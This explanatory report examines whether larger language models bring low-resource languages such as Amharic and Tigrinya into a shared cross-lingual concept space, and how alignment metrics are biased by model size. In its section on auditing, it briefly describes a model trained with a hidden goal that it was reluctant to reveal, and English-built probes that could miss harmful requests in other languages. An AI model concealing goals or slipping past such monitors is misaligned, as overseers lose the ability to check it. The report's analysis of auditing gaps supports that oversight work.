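# Does Model Scale Close the Cross-Lingual Alignment Gap for Low-Resource Languages?

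## What is a shared concept space, and which languages may be left out of it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers train it on trillions of words, usually with far more English than any other language, yet it can write fluently in dozens of languages. Researchers have found that much of the processing inside these networks depends little on the input language. A French sentence and its Chinese translation enter the network as different numbers and produce different words at the end, but the network represents them similarly in between. The region where this happens is the shared concept space. Languages with little training text may be partly or wholly outside it. Whether larger models bring them into it matters to anyone who checks a model by examining its internals.

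### From text to hidden states

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole common words, fragments of rarer ones, or punctuation marks. The model looks up a long list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers (32 in a mid-sized model such as Meta's Llama 3 8B). In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, so the numbers at the end of a sentence can reflect a word near its start. A multi-layer perceptron then processes each position separately. A token's list of numbers at a given layer is called its hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, outputs one token, and runs again on the text with that token added.

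Individual numbers in a hidden state rarely mean anything on their own. A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. So researchers look for features, which are directions in hidden states that each stand for one recognisable concept or pattern, such as smallness or French text. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained to rebuild hidden states from a large stock of features while allowing only a few to be active at once. This restriction tends to give each feature a meaning that a person can name.

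### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that their company, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder instead of a sparse autoencoder. The transcoder is a related network whose 30 million features stand in for the model's own neurons, which lets researchers trace how the features affect one another. They gave the model the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small".

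In the first layers, the active features are specific to the language. Some respond to a French opening quotation mark, others to the beginning of a Chinese document. Early features also combine the several tokens of the French word "contraire" into one unit. By the middle layers, features for smallness and oppositeness are active whatever the sentence's language, and together they activate features for largeness. The language features then combine with the largeness features to favour the right word in that language, "large", "grand" or "大".

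Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing one part at a time. When they suppressed the features for oppositeness and inserted synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym of "small" in the language of each sentence. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Swapping the early language features changed only the language of the answer. The synonym swap required unnaturally strong activation, about six times the features' level in the original English prompt.

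The overlap between the three languages was large but partial. Of 27 features that the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, and only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified diagrams. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published their successful cases.

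*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) had already found the same three stages in an open model, Llama 2, by checking which next word the hidden state at each layer pointed to. The early layers gave no legible word. In the middle layers a correct answer appeared, but its English form had a higher probability than its form in the input language. The input-language form became more probable only in the last layers. The paper calls these phases input space, concept space and output space. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) extends the finding to a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, and to prompts that call for a translation or the name of a local dish. The three stages are a simplification, and *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) divides the last one in two.

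It is less clear how English-centric the middle layers are. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) describes a workflow in which models convert a foreign question to English, work on it in English and switch back at the end. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) also finds a largely English-centric space, with differences between models. But *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that when a model trained mostly on Chinese processed English text, its intermediate layers were closer to Chinese. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) finds a mixture of English, French, Spanish and German in BLOOM, a deliberately multilingual model, where Llama 2 has English. These results suggest that the space leans towards whatever dominated the training text, so a language with little text has to connect to a space that other languages shaped.

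Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, test that connection directly in EuroLLM-1.7B, a small open model that covers mainly European languages. In their example, they average the hidden states that arise while the model translates "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian, then insert the average while the model translates the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. If the model outputs "moulin", the French for "mill", the averaged state carried a meaning independent of any language, and the model can express meanings from the shared space in French. For most language pairs, from early in training, the inserted states gave translations at least as accurate as the ordinary ones. The benefit was largest when the output language was English, followed by Chinese and then Russian, the same order as their shares of the training data.

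### Languages with little text

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training, however many people speak it. Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia, has about 35 million native speakers but accounts for only 0.0046% of the pages (roughly one in 22,000) in a 2026 crawl by Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training sets. That share comes from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, which software compiled from Common Crawl's statistics without a full audit, so the figure is reliable only to an order of magnitude. The underlying count is also rough because Common Crawl files each page under one main language, using a detector that covers only 160 languages.

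Text collections cleaned for training show how steep the drop is. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) contains about 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages, including 16 trillion in English, 584 billion in French and 3.2 billion in Basque. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) gives word counts for an earlier edition, which has 71 billion words of Dutch, 120 million of Odia, a language of eastern India, and 5.3 million of Northern Sotho, one of South Africa's official languages. Mossi, from Burkina Faso, has about 800,000 words, roughly as many as eight or ten novels.

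The little text there is can also be unusual or mislabelled. Oepen and colleagues found that in up to 25 of their smaller datasets, especially those for African languages, more than half of the documents came from biblical websites. Readers who checked random samples judged that 4 to 11 percent of the documents labelled as Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers, were in another language, compared with at most 1 percent for English or French. Model developers often use such text without filtering it for quality. For *Apertus* (2025), an open model with web data in 1,811 languages, the developers filtered for quality only in the 20 languages with the most data, because the volume falls so quickly after that.

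Researchers disagree on how little data makes a language low-resource. Körner and colleagues sort languages by their share of EuroLLM's training data, and their "low" group, at around 1 percent, consists of Estonian and Finnish. Finnish has 73 billion tokens in HPLT 3.0. Results for this group are weak evidence about Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

### Why a language might not join

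The simplest reason a language may be left out is that models have too little text to learn from. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on a single language, with versions trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes of text. They measured how similarly pairs of these models arrange the same translated sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity rose with each increase in data, but the two larger versions also had about three times as many parameters, so part of the rise may come from model size. The whole Mossi collection above is about four megabytes, less than the smallest Goldfish version was trained on.

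Poor tokenisation is a likelier cause in some languages than in others. A developer builds one tokeniser for all of a model's languages, mostly from high-resource text, so common English words stay whole while an Amharic word may break into many fragments. The early layers then have to do for nearly every word what they did for "contraire", with far less training in the language. This is a conjecture, because none of the experiments here isolates the effect of tokenisation. The Goldfish results, where each language has its own vocabulary, are compatible with it. In the middle layers, Amharic scored 0.81 against English, about the same as Swahili (0.82) and Northern Uzbek (0.80). However, unrelated Amharic and English sentences scored 0.41, compared with about 0.25 for the other languages, so the margin that reflects shared meaning was smallest for Amharic.

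Another factor is contact with other languages in the training data, through translated texts, mixed-language pages or a close relative. EuroLLM's training data contained no Swahili, Welsh or Cantonese. Körner and colleagues found that the model largely failed to translate words into or out of Swahili and Welsh but handled Cantonese fairly well, especially to and from Mandarin, which they attribute to the similarity of the two. Tigrinya has no similar language with as much data as Mandarin; the best-known language that shares its script is Amharic. In the last tenth of EuroLLM's training, the developers replaced translations that mostly ran through English with texts that exist in many languages at once, and accuracy improved, notably for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues credit the new translations, but the developers also raised the share of high-quality text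 from 9 to 34 percent in that phase, so the cause is uncertain.

Zhou and colleagues provide the best argument that contact between languages is unnecessary, since their models were trained on almost no text in a second language and still arranged meanings similarly. They could rotate a hidden state from an English model, insert it into a German one and change the answer to a factual question in most cases. The rotation matters because two languages may have the same arrangement of meanings but different orientations. Contact may be what gives them the same orientation inside a single model, which a tool that looks for a fixed direction needs.

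### Three claims that sound alike

Cross-lingual alignment is how much more similar a model's hidden states are for a text and its translation than for unrelated texts. The alignment gap is the difference between high-resource and low-resource languages in their alignment with English. This gap is wide in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Liu and Niehues (2025) used the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to pick out a sentence's translation from a set of candidates, across 35 languages. The average success rate peaked in the middle layers but was below 50 percent even there. The rate for low-resource languages, as classified by Meta's No Language Left Behind translation project, was less than half that average.

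As models gain parameters, low-resource languages may join the shared concept space, or the languages with plenty of text may keep converging among themselves while the rest stay where they were. Evidence that sharing grows with size does not by itself show which of these happens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does, but the languages were English, French and Chinese, which all have plenty of text.

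Higher average alignment, a narrower gap and the inclusion of every language in the shared space are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. Suppose, with invented scores, that a small model scores 60 on high-resource languages and 20 on low-resource ones, and a larger model scores 80 and 30. Alignment has risen for both groups, but the gap has widened from 40 points to 50. Measured as a ratio, the gap has narrowed instead, because the low-resource score has risen from a third of the high-resource score to three-eighths. If the larger model scores 70 and 45, the gap narrows to 25 points. But that 45 could be the average of one language at 75 and another at 15, and the second would still be outside the shared space.

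The last of these matters most to auditors. An internals-based audit reads a model's hidden states or features as well as its outputs, because outputs can mislead. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, and although it was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, they found features for it inside the model. Auditors mostly build and test such detectors in English, often as a probe, a simple classifier on hidden states. *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser, 2024) defines alignment partly by whether a classifier trained in one language can pick up the relevant patterns in another. Liu and Niehues found that the better the middle layers matched a language with the others, the better a skill the model had learned in five high-resource languages carried over to it. If the model represents Tigrinya differently, an English detector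 can return a low reading on a harmful Tigrinya request, and the auditor can't tell that reading from a clean result.

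## How can alignment be compared between a small model and a large one?

A higher alignment score in a larger model counts as progress only if the score measures the same thing in both models. Larger models have longer hidden states and usually more layers, and both can change the score even when the model treats the languages no differently. Researchers use four main measures. The retrieval score is the share of sentences whose nearest match is their translation. Feature overlap is the share of active features that a text and its translation have in common. Neuron overlap is the share of the most informative neurons for a grammatical property that two languages have in common. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures, from 0 to 1, how similarly a model arranges the same sentences in two languages. Model size affects all four in different ways and to different degrees.

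### The retrieval score

*MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a retrieval score for models trained mostly on English. The score needs only sentences and their translations, which exist for many more languages than exams or question sets do.

The method first turns each sentence into a single list of numbers. A model reads from left to right, so a token's hidden state reflects only that token and the ones before it. A plain average would give too much weight to the opening words, which the model processed with little context. Kargaran and colleagues therefore weight tokens by position. In a sentence of T tokens, the token at position t gets the weight

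t / (1 + 2 + … + T)

so the four tokens of a short sentence count for 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. They calculate this weighted average separately at every layer. Using the last token alone worked nearly as well on modern text but worse on Bible verses. They suspect that models have memorised the verses, so that the last hidden state mostly encodes the next word of the verse.

The next step compares every sentence in the language with every English sentence by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Write cᵢⱼ for the cosine between sentence i in the language and sentence j in English, so that cᵢᵢ belongs to a sentence and its own translation. For n sentences, the score at one layer is

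score = (1/n) × Σᵢ [cᵢᵢ > cᵢⱼ and cᵢᵢ > cⱼᵢ for every j ≠ i]

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A sentence counts only if its translation is the best match in both directions. Here is an invented example with three Swahili sentences, A, B and C, and their English translations:

| | English A | English B | English C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili A | **0.90** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
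| Swahili B | 0.84 | **0.86** | 0.88 |
| Swahili C | 0.70 | 0.72 | **0.75** |

The retrieval score is 1/3, even though the translations, in bold, have a seemingly high average cosine of 0.84, because only pair A has the highest value in both its row and its column. Swahili B is closer to English C (0.88) than to its own translation (0.86). Swahili C is closest to its own translation, but English C is closer to both of the other Swahili sentences.

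Chance adds little to the score. The cell cᵢᵢ shares its row and column with 2n − 2 other cells, so if the cosines were random, it would be the largest of the 2n − 1 with probability 1/(2n − 1), or 0.5 percent for 100 sentences. Kargaran and colleagues calculate that a random table of that size would score 0.05 or more about once in 6,000 tries. The formula does not depend on the width of the hidden state, so a larger model is no more likely to score well by chance.

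Retrieval accuracy depends on the number of sentences, because each additional candidate is another chance to pick the wrong translation. Zhou and colleagues ran a one-way retrieval test on pairs of their single-language models, after rotating one model's hidden states to fit the other's. Accuracy was 89 percent with roughly 1,000 candidates and 78 percent with roughly 5,000. Two models' scores are comparable only if both were measured on the same number of sentences.

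The choice of test sentences matters just as much. In *From Neurons to Semantics*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured two-way retrieval in Llama 3.1 8B for languages they classed as head or long-tail by amount of data. On FLORES-200, a set of sentences from Wikimedia sites that people translated into about 200 languages, the head languages scored 84 percent and the long-tail ones 41, a gap of 43 points. On Tatoeba, a collection with many near-identical sentences, the same model scored 17 and 10, a gap of 7. When they replaced hidden states with a record of which neurons in the multi-layer perceptrons were active, the Tatoeba scores rose to 58 and 32 and the gap to 25 points, while the FLORES scores barely changed. Gaps from different studies are therefore comparable only if the test sentences and the kind of representation match.

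### Why raw cosine misleads

Skipping the retrieval step and reporting only the average cosine between translations would be simpler but misleading, because unrelated sentences also score high. In the table above, the six pairs that are not translations average 0.80, only 0.04 below the real translations. Hidden states tend to crowd into a narrow range of directions, so almost any two sentences look similar. The degree of crowding differs between languages and can also differ between a small model and a large one, in which case the average cosine would differ even if both models matched meanings equally well.

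Kargaran and colleagues tested how much this matters with two models of about 7 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 1 and Meta's Llama 1. For each of 116 languages, they computed the average cosine between English sentences and their translations, and between English sentences and unrelated ones, using last-token states from five layers. Across languages, the two averages had a correlation of 0.92 in Gemma 1 and 0.91 in Llama 1, so languages whose translations had a high cosine with English mostly had a high cosine for unrelated sentences too.

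The retrieval score tracked the models' accuracy more closely than the raw cosine of translations did on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test that exists in all of these languages. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.93 in Gemma 1 and 0.84 in Llama 1, compared with 0.77 and 0.65 for raw cosine. Raw cosine is still useful, but much of it reflects how crowded a language's hidden states are.

### Neuron overlap and its shrinking chance level

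Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, compared languages by the neurons that encode a grammatical property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. A neuron here is one position in the hidden state. For each language, they trained a probe on words with grammatical labels and picked the 50 neurons that best predicted the label. The overlap between two languages is the percentage of those 50 neurons that they share, so ten neurons in common give 20 percent. The method needs no translations, but it does need text with grammatical labels on every word, and few low-resource languages have enough of it.

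Wang and colleagues applied this method to three sizes of BLOOM, with hidden states 1,024, 1,536 and 2,048 numbers wide. If the probe picked 50 neurons at random for each language, two languages would share an average of 50/width of them, or 4.9, 3.3 and 2.4 percent respectively. An overlap of 10 percent would therefore be about twice the chance level in the smallest model and four times the chance level in the largest. In the smallest BLOOM, overlap for grammatical case averaged 7 percent, which is not far above chance.

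Subtracting the chance level is easy, but it doesn't correct for how widely each model spreads a property across its neurons. Fifty neurons are nearly 5 percent of the small model's hidden state and under 2.5 percent of the large one's. If the large model spreads the same property over more neurons, a list of 50 captures less of it, and the probe selects from many neurons of similar value. Two languages could then have different lists even though the model represents the property identically in both. Choosing 100 neurons at width 2,048 would equalise the chance levels, but it assumes that a property takes up a fixed share of the model, which nobody has shown.

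The choice of layers also favoured the smallest model. Wang and colleagues studied layers 13 and 17 in models of every size because overlap for number and gender peaked there in the smallest one. In the larger models, it may peak in other layers.

### Feature overlap and its dictionary

Feature overlap is the number of features active on both a text and its translation, divided by the number active on either. If 100 features are active on an English sentence, 100 on its Swahili translation, and 40 on both, the overlap is 40/160, or 0.25.

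The features belong to a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool, not to the model itself, and comparing two models usually means training a separate dictionary of features for each. Researchers choose how many features the dictionary holds and how many may be active at once, and both choices affect the result. A larger dictionary tends to split a broad feature into narrower ones, so one feature for largeness might become separate features for large buildings and large sums of money, or for largeness in separate languages. Overlap would then fall although the model had not changed. If researchers give a larger model a larger dictionary, they change both the model and the dictionary size at once.

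The text used to train the dictionary can also distort the result. A dictionary trained mainly on English is unlikely to include features specific to Amharic, so it may describe Amharic text with generic features or features for word fragments. That could lower the measured overlap by missing what the two languages share, or raise it by leaving out what is particular to Amharic.

With any dictionary, unrelated texts share some features, such as those for full stops, the beginning of a text or the style of a news report. Suppose the English sentence above shares 25 features with an unrelated Swahili sentence. The baseline is then 25/175, or 0.14, and only the remaining 0.11 of the overlap reflects shared meaning. The baseline has to be measured separately for each language and model size, because either can change it.

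### CKA and the width of the hidden state

CKA starts from two tables of hidden states, X for English and Y for the other language, with one row per sentence in the same order. The researcher subtracts the average of each column and computes

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is high when sentences that lie close together in English also lie close together in the other language. Rotating all the hidden states of one language, or stretching them evenly, leaves it unchanged.

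CKA measures whether two models arrange meanings in a similar way, regardless of orientation, while retrieval also depends on the orientations matching. Before Zhou and colleagues rotated one model's hidden states to fit the other's, CKA averaged 0.71 at the last layer and retrieval returned the right translation in 0.2 percent of cases. The rotation raised retrieval to 89 percent and left CKA at 0.71.

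The more serious difficulty for size comparisons is that CKA's chance level grows with width. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two sets of random, unrelated states produce a positive CKA that rises with the ratio of width to number of samples. For purely random numbers, this CKA is roughly width/(width + n), where n is the number of samples. With 1,000 sentences, that gives 0.80 at width 4,096 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 0.89 at width 8,192 (Llama 3.1 70B). Real hidden states are far from random, and their dimensions are correlated, which has the same effect as a smaller width. In Zhou and colleagues' models, unrelated sentences averaged 0.17 to 0.18. Still, at a fixed number of sentences, the bias favours the wider model. Gröger and colleagues also prove, for an idealised case, that width inflates CKA even when the two sets share a real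 signal.

They found the effect when they compared language models with image models on 1,024 pictures and captions. Earlier work had reported that representations of text and images grow more alike as models improve. Raw CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability, but this fell to 0.45 after correction, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with size. Neighbour-based measures kept their trend. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for the overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. The chance level of that overlap is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, regardless of width. These results concern images and captions, not translations, but the same arithmetic applies, which is a good reason to trust the retrieval score over CKA when the two disagree about the effect of size.

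The correction is simple. The researcher shuffles the sentences of one language so that nothing lines up, recomputes the score, and repeats this a few hundred times. The value that only 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed becomes the new zero:

corrected score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

The corrected score is zero for anything below the threshold and 1 for a perfect match. With the scores for unrelated sentences as rough thresholds, the Goldfish models for Amharic and Swahili score 0.68 and 0.76, although their raw CKA with English was almost equal in the middle layers. The two models have the same architecture, so the difference comes from the languages and their training text, and correcting for width alone would not remove it.

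### One number from many layers

All four measures give a value for each layer, but comparing models usually requires a single number. Kargaran and colleagues tried both the average over all layers and the value at the best layer.

Comparing models by their best layer favours those with more layers, because the highest of many noisy values tends to be higher than the highest of a few. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with random data, where the best CKA rose as they added layers even though there was no real alignment. Correcting each layer separately and then taking the best did not remove this bias. The correction has to use the best layer from each shuffle of the data as well.

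For the retrieval score, the larger model's advantage from having more layers to choose from is probably small. With 100 sentences, the standard error of one layer's score is at most about 0.05. If all layers had the same true score and independent errors, the best of 80 layers (Llama 3.1 70B) would beat the best of 32 (Llama 3.1 8B) by less than 0.02 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar errors, which should make the advantage even smaller.

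Averaging alignment scores over all layers can hide a real gain. Suppose a 32-layer model scores 0.6 in 16 layers and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.3. An 80-layer model that scores 0.8 in 30 layers and 0 in the rest also averages 0.3, even though its best layers align the languages better. Something like this may have happened with Llama 3.1. Across 116 languages on FLORES, the layer average rose only from 0.40 at 8 billion parameters to 0.41 at 70 billion, while the best-layer score rose from 0.65 to 0.77. On Bible verses, both rose clearly, the layer average from 0.21 to 0.32 and the best-layer score from 0.42 to 0.66.

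Of the two summaries, the best-layer score is closer to what an auditor needs, because an auditor can choose which layers to read. But the best layer may differ between languages, and a probe reads from one fixed layer. Scoring every language at the same layer would be a stricter test than either summary.

### Ceilings, floors and 100 sentences

A retrieval score cannot exceed 1, and some languages are already at or near that limit. For each language, Kargaran and colleagues publish the best-layer retrieval score multiplied by the model's accuracy on English reading questions. In Llama 3.1 8B this figure is 0.88 for both French and English, so French has a retrieval score of 1 or very close to it. A larger model can't improve on that, so any gain in Swahili narrows the gap with French, even if the larger model also separates French translations from the other candidate sentences by a wider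 margin. A harder test with thousands of similar sentences would lower the French score and show whether French still gains with scale.

Scores also have a floor. A language that scores near chance in a small model can hardly score lower, so the gap widens if it stays there while better-supported languages improve. If larger models raise one language after another from the floor to the ceiling, the gap will first widen and then narrow, so a study's result depends on the range of model sizes it covers. Readers need to see each group's scores beside the gap to tell why it changed.

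The number of test sentences limits how small a difference can be detected. For a score s from n sentences, the standard error is about √(s(1 − s)/n). With 100 sentences and a score of 0.5, this is 0.05, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The standard error of the difference between two models can reach 0.07 if their errors are independent, but it is usually smaller because both models are tested on the same sentences and tend to get the same ones wrong. Averaging over 100 languages reduces the error less than it seems to, because a confusing sentence is likely to be confusing in many translations. A 5-point rise in one language is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, since it could be sampling error, but a 30-point rise is much stronger evidence.

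Faulty translations lower a language's score in every model, which is easy to mistake for poor alignment. Kargaran and colleagues removed the Cantonese part of FLORES because it wasn't Cantonese, and they note that some Bible translations use outdated spelling. On FLORES, Llama 1 scored higher than Llama 2 at the best layer (0.36 against 0.25), but on the Bible it scored lower (0.24 against 0.27). A model can also shift all its hidden states for a language by the same amount. This can make certain English sentences the nearest match for nearly everything in that language, which lowers the retrieval score. The shift doesn't affect CKA, which subtracts the averages.

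### Two models differ in more than size

Even a perfect measure of alignment would not show whether size caused the difference between two models, because they usually also differ in training data, tokeniser, length of training and random starting state. To control for these factors, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, trained 40 models of 310 million parameters with the same architecture, tokeniser and training recipe. They tested whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. They compared where 1,000 English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red against white, in bilingual and English-only models. From each difference, they subtracted the average difference between English-only models that varied only in their random starting state.

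The remaining difference was above zero in all 32 comparisons, so the second language had an effect. The size of that effect depended on how the models were matched. With shared English documents, the median difference was 0.16 when both models had trained on the same amount of English and 0.53 when both had trained for the same number of steps.

To isolate the effect of size, a comparison needs models of different sizes trained on the same text. The Goldfish models don't allow this because the larger ones always had more text, though they do allow a comparison of different amounts of text at the same size. The three BLOOM sizes are better suited because they share a tokeniser and a training collection, and each trained on about 341 billion tokens. However, only one training run of each BLOOM size was released, as is usual, so outsiders can't tell how much of a small difference between two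 sizes is due to chance variation between runs.

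## Why might a larger model share more, or less, between languages?

Researchers disagree about whether larger models should share more or less between languages. Some argue that models share representations between languages because their capacity is limited, so a model with more parameters would share less. Others argue that larger models learn concepts general enough to apply across many languages, while small models leave out the rarer languages.

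### The bottleneck argument

Much of the knowledge that helps a model predict French text, such as the fact that fires are hot, also helps it predict Hindi. A model with enough parameters could store this knowledge separately for each language. A small model has too few parameters for the duplicates, so training pushes it towards one representation that serves both.

In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) proposed limited capacity as the reason why multilingual BERT, an early model trained on 104 Wikipedias, matched languages without training on translations. To test this, they made a "Fake-English" copy of a simplified English New Testament by giving every token a new number, which keeps the grammar and meaning but leaves the two texts with no tokens in common. They then trained two models on both texts, one with hidden states 64 numbers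 wide and the other 768. On a score from 0 to 1 that averages sentence retrieval and word translation, the small model reached 0.70 and the large one 0.58. The large model was worse only at word translation, and both models scored 0.97 on sentence retrieval in the middle layers.

Removing cues that the two languages shared made the effect larger. These cues were the markers for a token's position, special tokens such as the one for a blank, and a training step that swaps in random words from either language. Without them, the small model scored 0.12 and the large one 0.00. So the cues mattered much more than model size, at least in this range.

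The large model had also come close to memorising its 228,000 words of training text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 2 on that text, compared with 9 for the small model, but on unseen text it was 261, compared with 217. A modern model trained on trillions of tokens cannot memorise most of them, but it could memorise a few hundred thousand words of Mossi, so the result may be more relevant to low-resource languages than to French.

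The main current version of the argument, from Riemenschneider and Frank's *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025), adds that sharing develops in stages. In this account, a model first learns separate encodings for "house", "casa" and "Haus", then merges them into one concept of a dwelling when it runs out of room to memorise.

This argument implies that scaling could hurt languages with very little text. Storing such a language separately takes little capacity, so it should be among the first that a growing model no longer needs to merge with the others.

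### The abstraction argument

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) hypothesizes that models learn "generalizable abstractions that enable more efficient learning of new languages". In support, it reports that very different languages share features for grammatical concepts, and that changing these features alters a model's behaviour in several languages.

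A larger model might share more between languages because connecting a language to shared concepts takes parameters. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) starts from the premise that every language needs some parameters of its own, however much it shares, so each added language uses up part of a fixed budget. This "curse of multilinguality" is worst in small models. The paper studies a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each token. It argues that in high-resource languages the small model is a less precise version of the large one, whereas in low-resource languages it gets no benefit from the other languages and diverges from the large model. On this account, limited capacity keeps low-resource languages from sharing, whereas the bottleneck argument predicts that it makes languages share more.

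Low-resource languages should then gain the most from size. A large model already has its concepts from English and other languages with plenty of text, so it needs Tigrinya text only to learn which Tigrinya words go with which concepts. Below some amount, there would be too little text even for that. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) hints at such a floor. It covers 250 languages and reports that with little training text, smaller models can perform about as well as larger ones, though its largest model had only 45 million parameters.

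### Does a shortage of room produce sharing?

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, tested the premise of the bottleneck argument on artificial languages like Fake-English. They created up to eight copies of English with separate tokens and trained models of six sizes, from 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters, on about 131 billion tokens. That is far more text than models this small can absorb, so merging the copies would have saved a lot of the models' scarce capacity.

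The models mostly failed to merge the copies. At every size, models with more copies learned more slowly and ended with a higher prediction error. In one comparison, a 42-million-parameter model needed five times as many training steps to reach the same error with eight copies as with one.

A merged solution existed, but ordinary training from a random start did not find it. When Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens in every copy the same starting values, the model learned as fast as if there were only one copy. They could also duplicate the token entries of a trained one-copy model and, after a little more training, get a model of eight copies that took up no more room.

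Translations between the copies helped less than expected. The models quickly learned to translate almost perfectly but still kept the copies separate. At about 1 billion parameters, translations lowered the error with eight copies only when they made up half of the training text, and they never lowered it with two copies. Real languages are easier to merge because they share names, digits and loanwords. Howe and Wingate report that real languages trained together fall between full sharing and full separation, but that small models keep them almost entirely separate early in training.

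These results weaken the bottleneck argument, since limited capacity did not reliably make a model share between languages. They also point to a disadvantage of learning languages separately that does not depend on capacity. If a language makes up a fraction ε of the training text and the model learns it separately, the model may need 1/ε times as much text in total to learn it as well as a model trained only on that language. Suppose Amharic's share of the training text equalled its share of Common Crawl pages, about one in 22,000. A model that learned Amharic separately would then need about 22,000 times as much text as a model trained on Amharic alone, and adding parameters would not reduce that figure.

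Sharing may also need some signal that links the languages. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) analyses a simplified model of two languages with the same underlying structure, and tests whether a probe trained on hidden states from one language works on the other. More training data improved the result only if some of the text mixed the two languages. Without mixed text, meanings came to be arranged the same way in both languages, but the probe never worked across them. This fits the single-language models of Zhou and colleagues, whose arrangements grew more alike with more data but matched only after a rotation. It also fits Dufter and Schütze's finding that removing shared cues reduced sharing between languages. A language that rarely appears next to English may lack this signal in a model of any size.

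### Three sizes of BLOOM

BLOOM models can be used to test the effect of scale on real languages, because the planned difference between them is the number of parameters. Wang and colleagues measured neuron overlap in the versions with 560 million, 1.1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, for number, gender and part of speech, in up to 13 languages. They used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Six were usable for the smallest of these models, eight for the middle one and four for the largest.

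Overlap rose steadily only in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, although Wang and colleagues had expected a gradual rise. The smallest model had the highest overlap for most of training, as the bottleneck argument would suggest, but its overlap collapsed almost to nothing at step 600,000, near the end of its training. The middle model's overlap collapsed similarly at step 400,000 and later recovered. At both points the models had also got worse in English, and their ability to apply a skill learned in English to other languages was close to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that alignment may grow predictably with scale only above some threshold size, which could be tested on the 3-billion and 7.1-billion versions of BLOOM.

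The smallest model leads partly because it is narrower, which raises its chance level about 2.5 points above the largest model's. A lead of that size is therefore not evidence of more sharing. Number and gender overlapped more than any other property, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole lead for them, but the choice of layers and the fixed list of 50 neurons may account for some of the rest.

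At least one of the collapses may be due to a faulty checkpoint. Wang and colleagues mention a possible saving error, and they had already discarded several duplicate checkpoints. Riemenschneider and Frank, who used the same 560-million-parameter model, excluded two of its checkpoints as apparently corrupted. Their results for the remaining checkpoints end at step 400,000, so the excluded ones very likely include step 600,000, where the collapse appeared. The finished model also shows clear overlap between languages for number and gender, which would be strange if that overlap had really disappeared just before the end of training. The collapse in the 1.1-billion-parameter model remains unexplained.

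The steady rise in the largest model is also weak evidence, since four values in random order would be ascending one time in 24. Wang and colleagues discarded that model's checkpoints at steps 250,000 and 300,000 as duplicates, so there are no results for the last stretch of training, when the smallest model had its collapse.

To check whether overlap correlates with transfer, they also trained each checkpoint on a task in English and tested it in other languages. The table shows the correlation across checkpoints between average overlap and average accuracy.

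| BLOOM size | Usable checkpoints | Correlation, sentence inference | Correlation, part-of-speech tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 6 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 1.1 billion | 8 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

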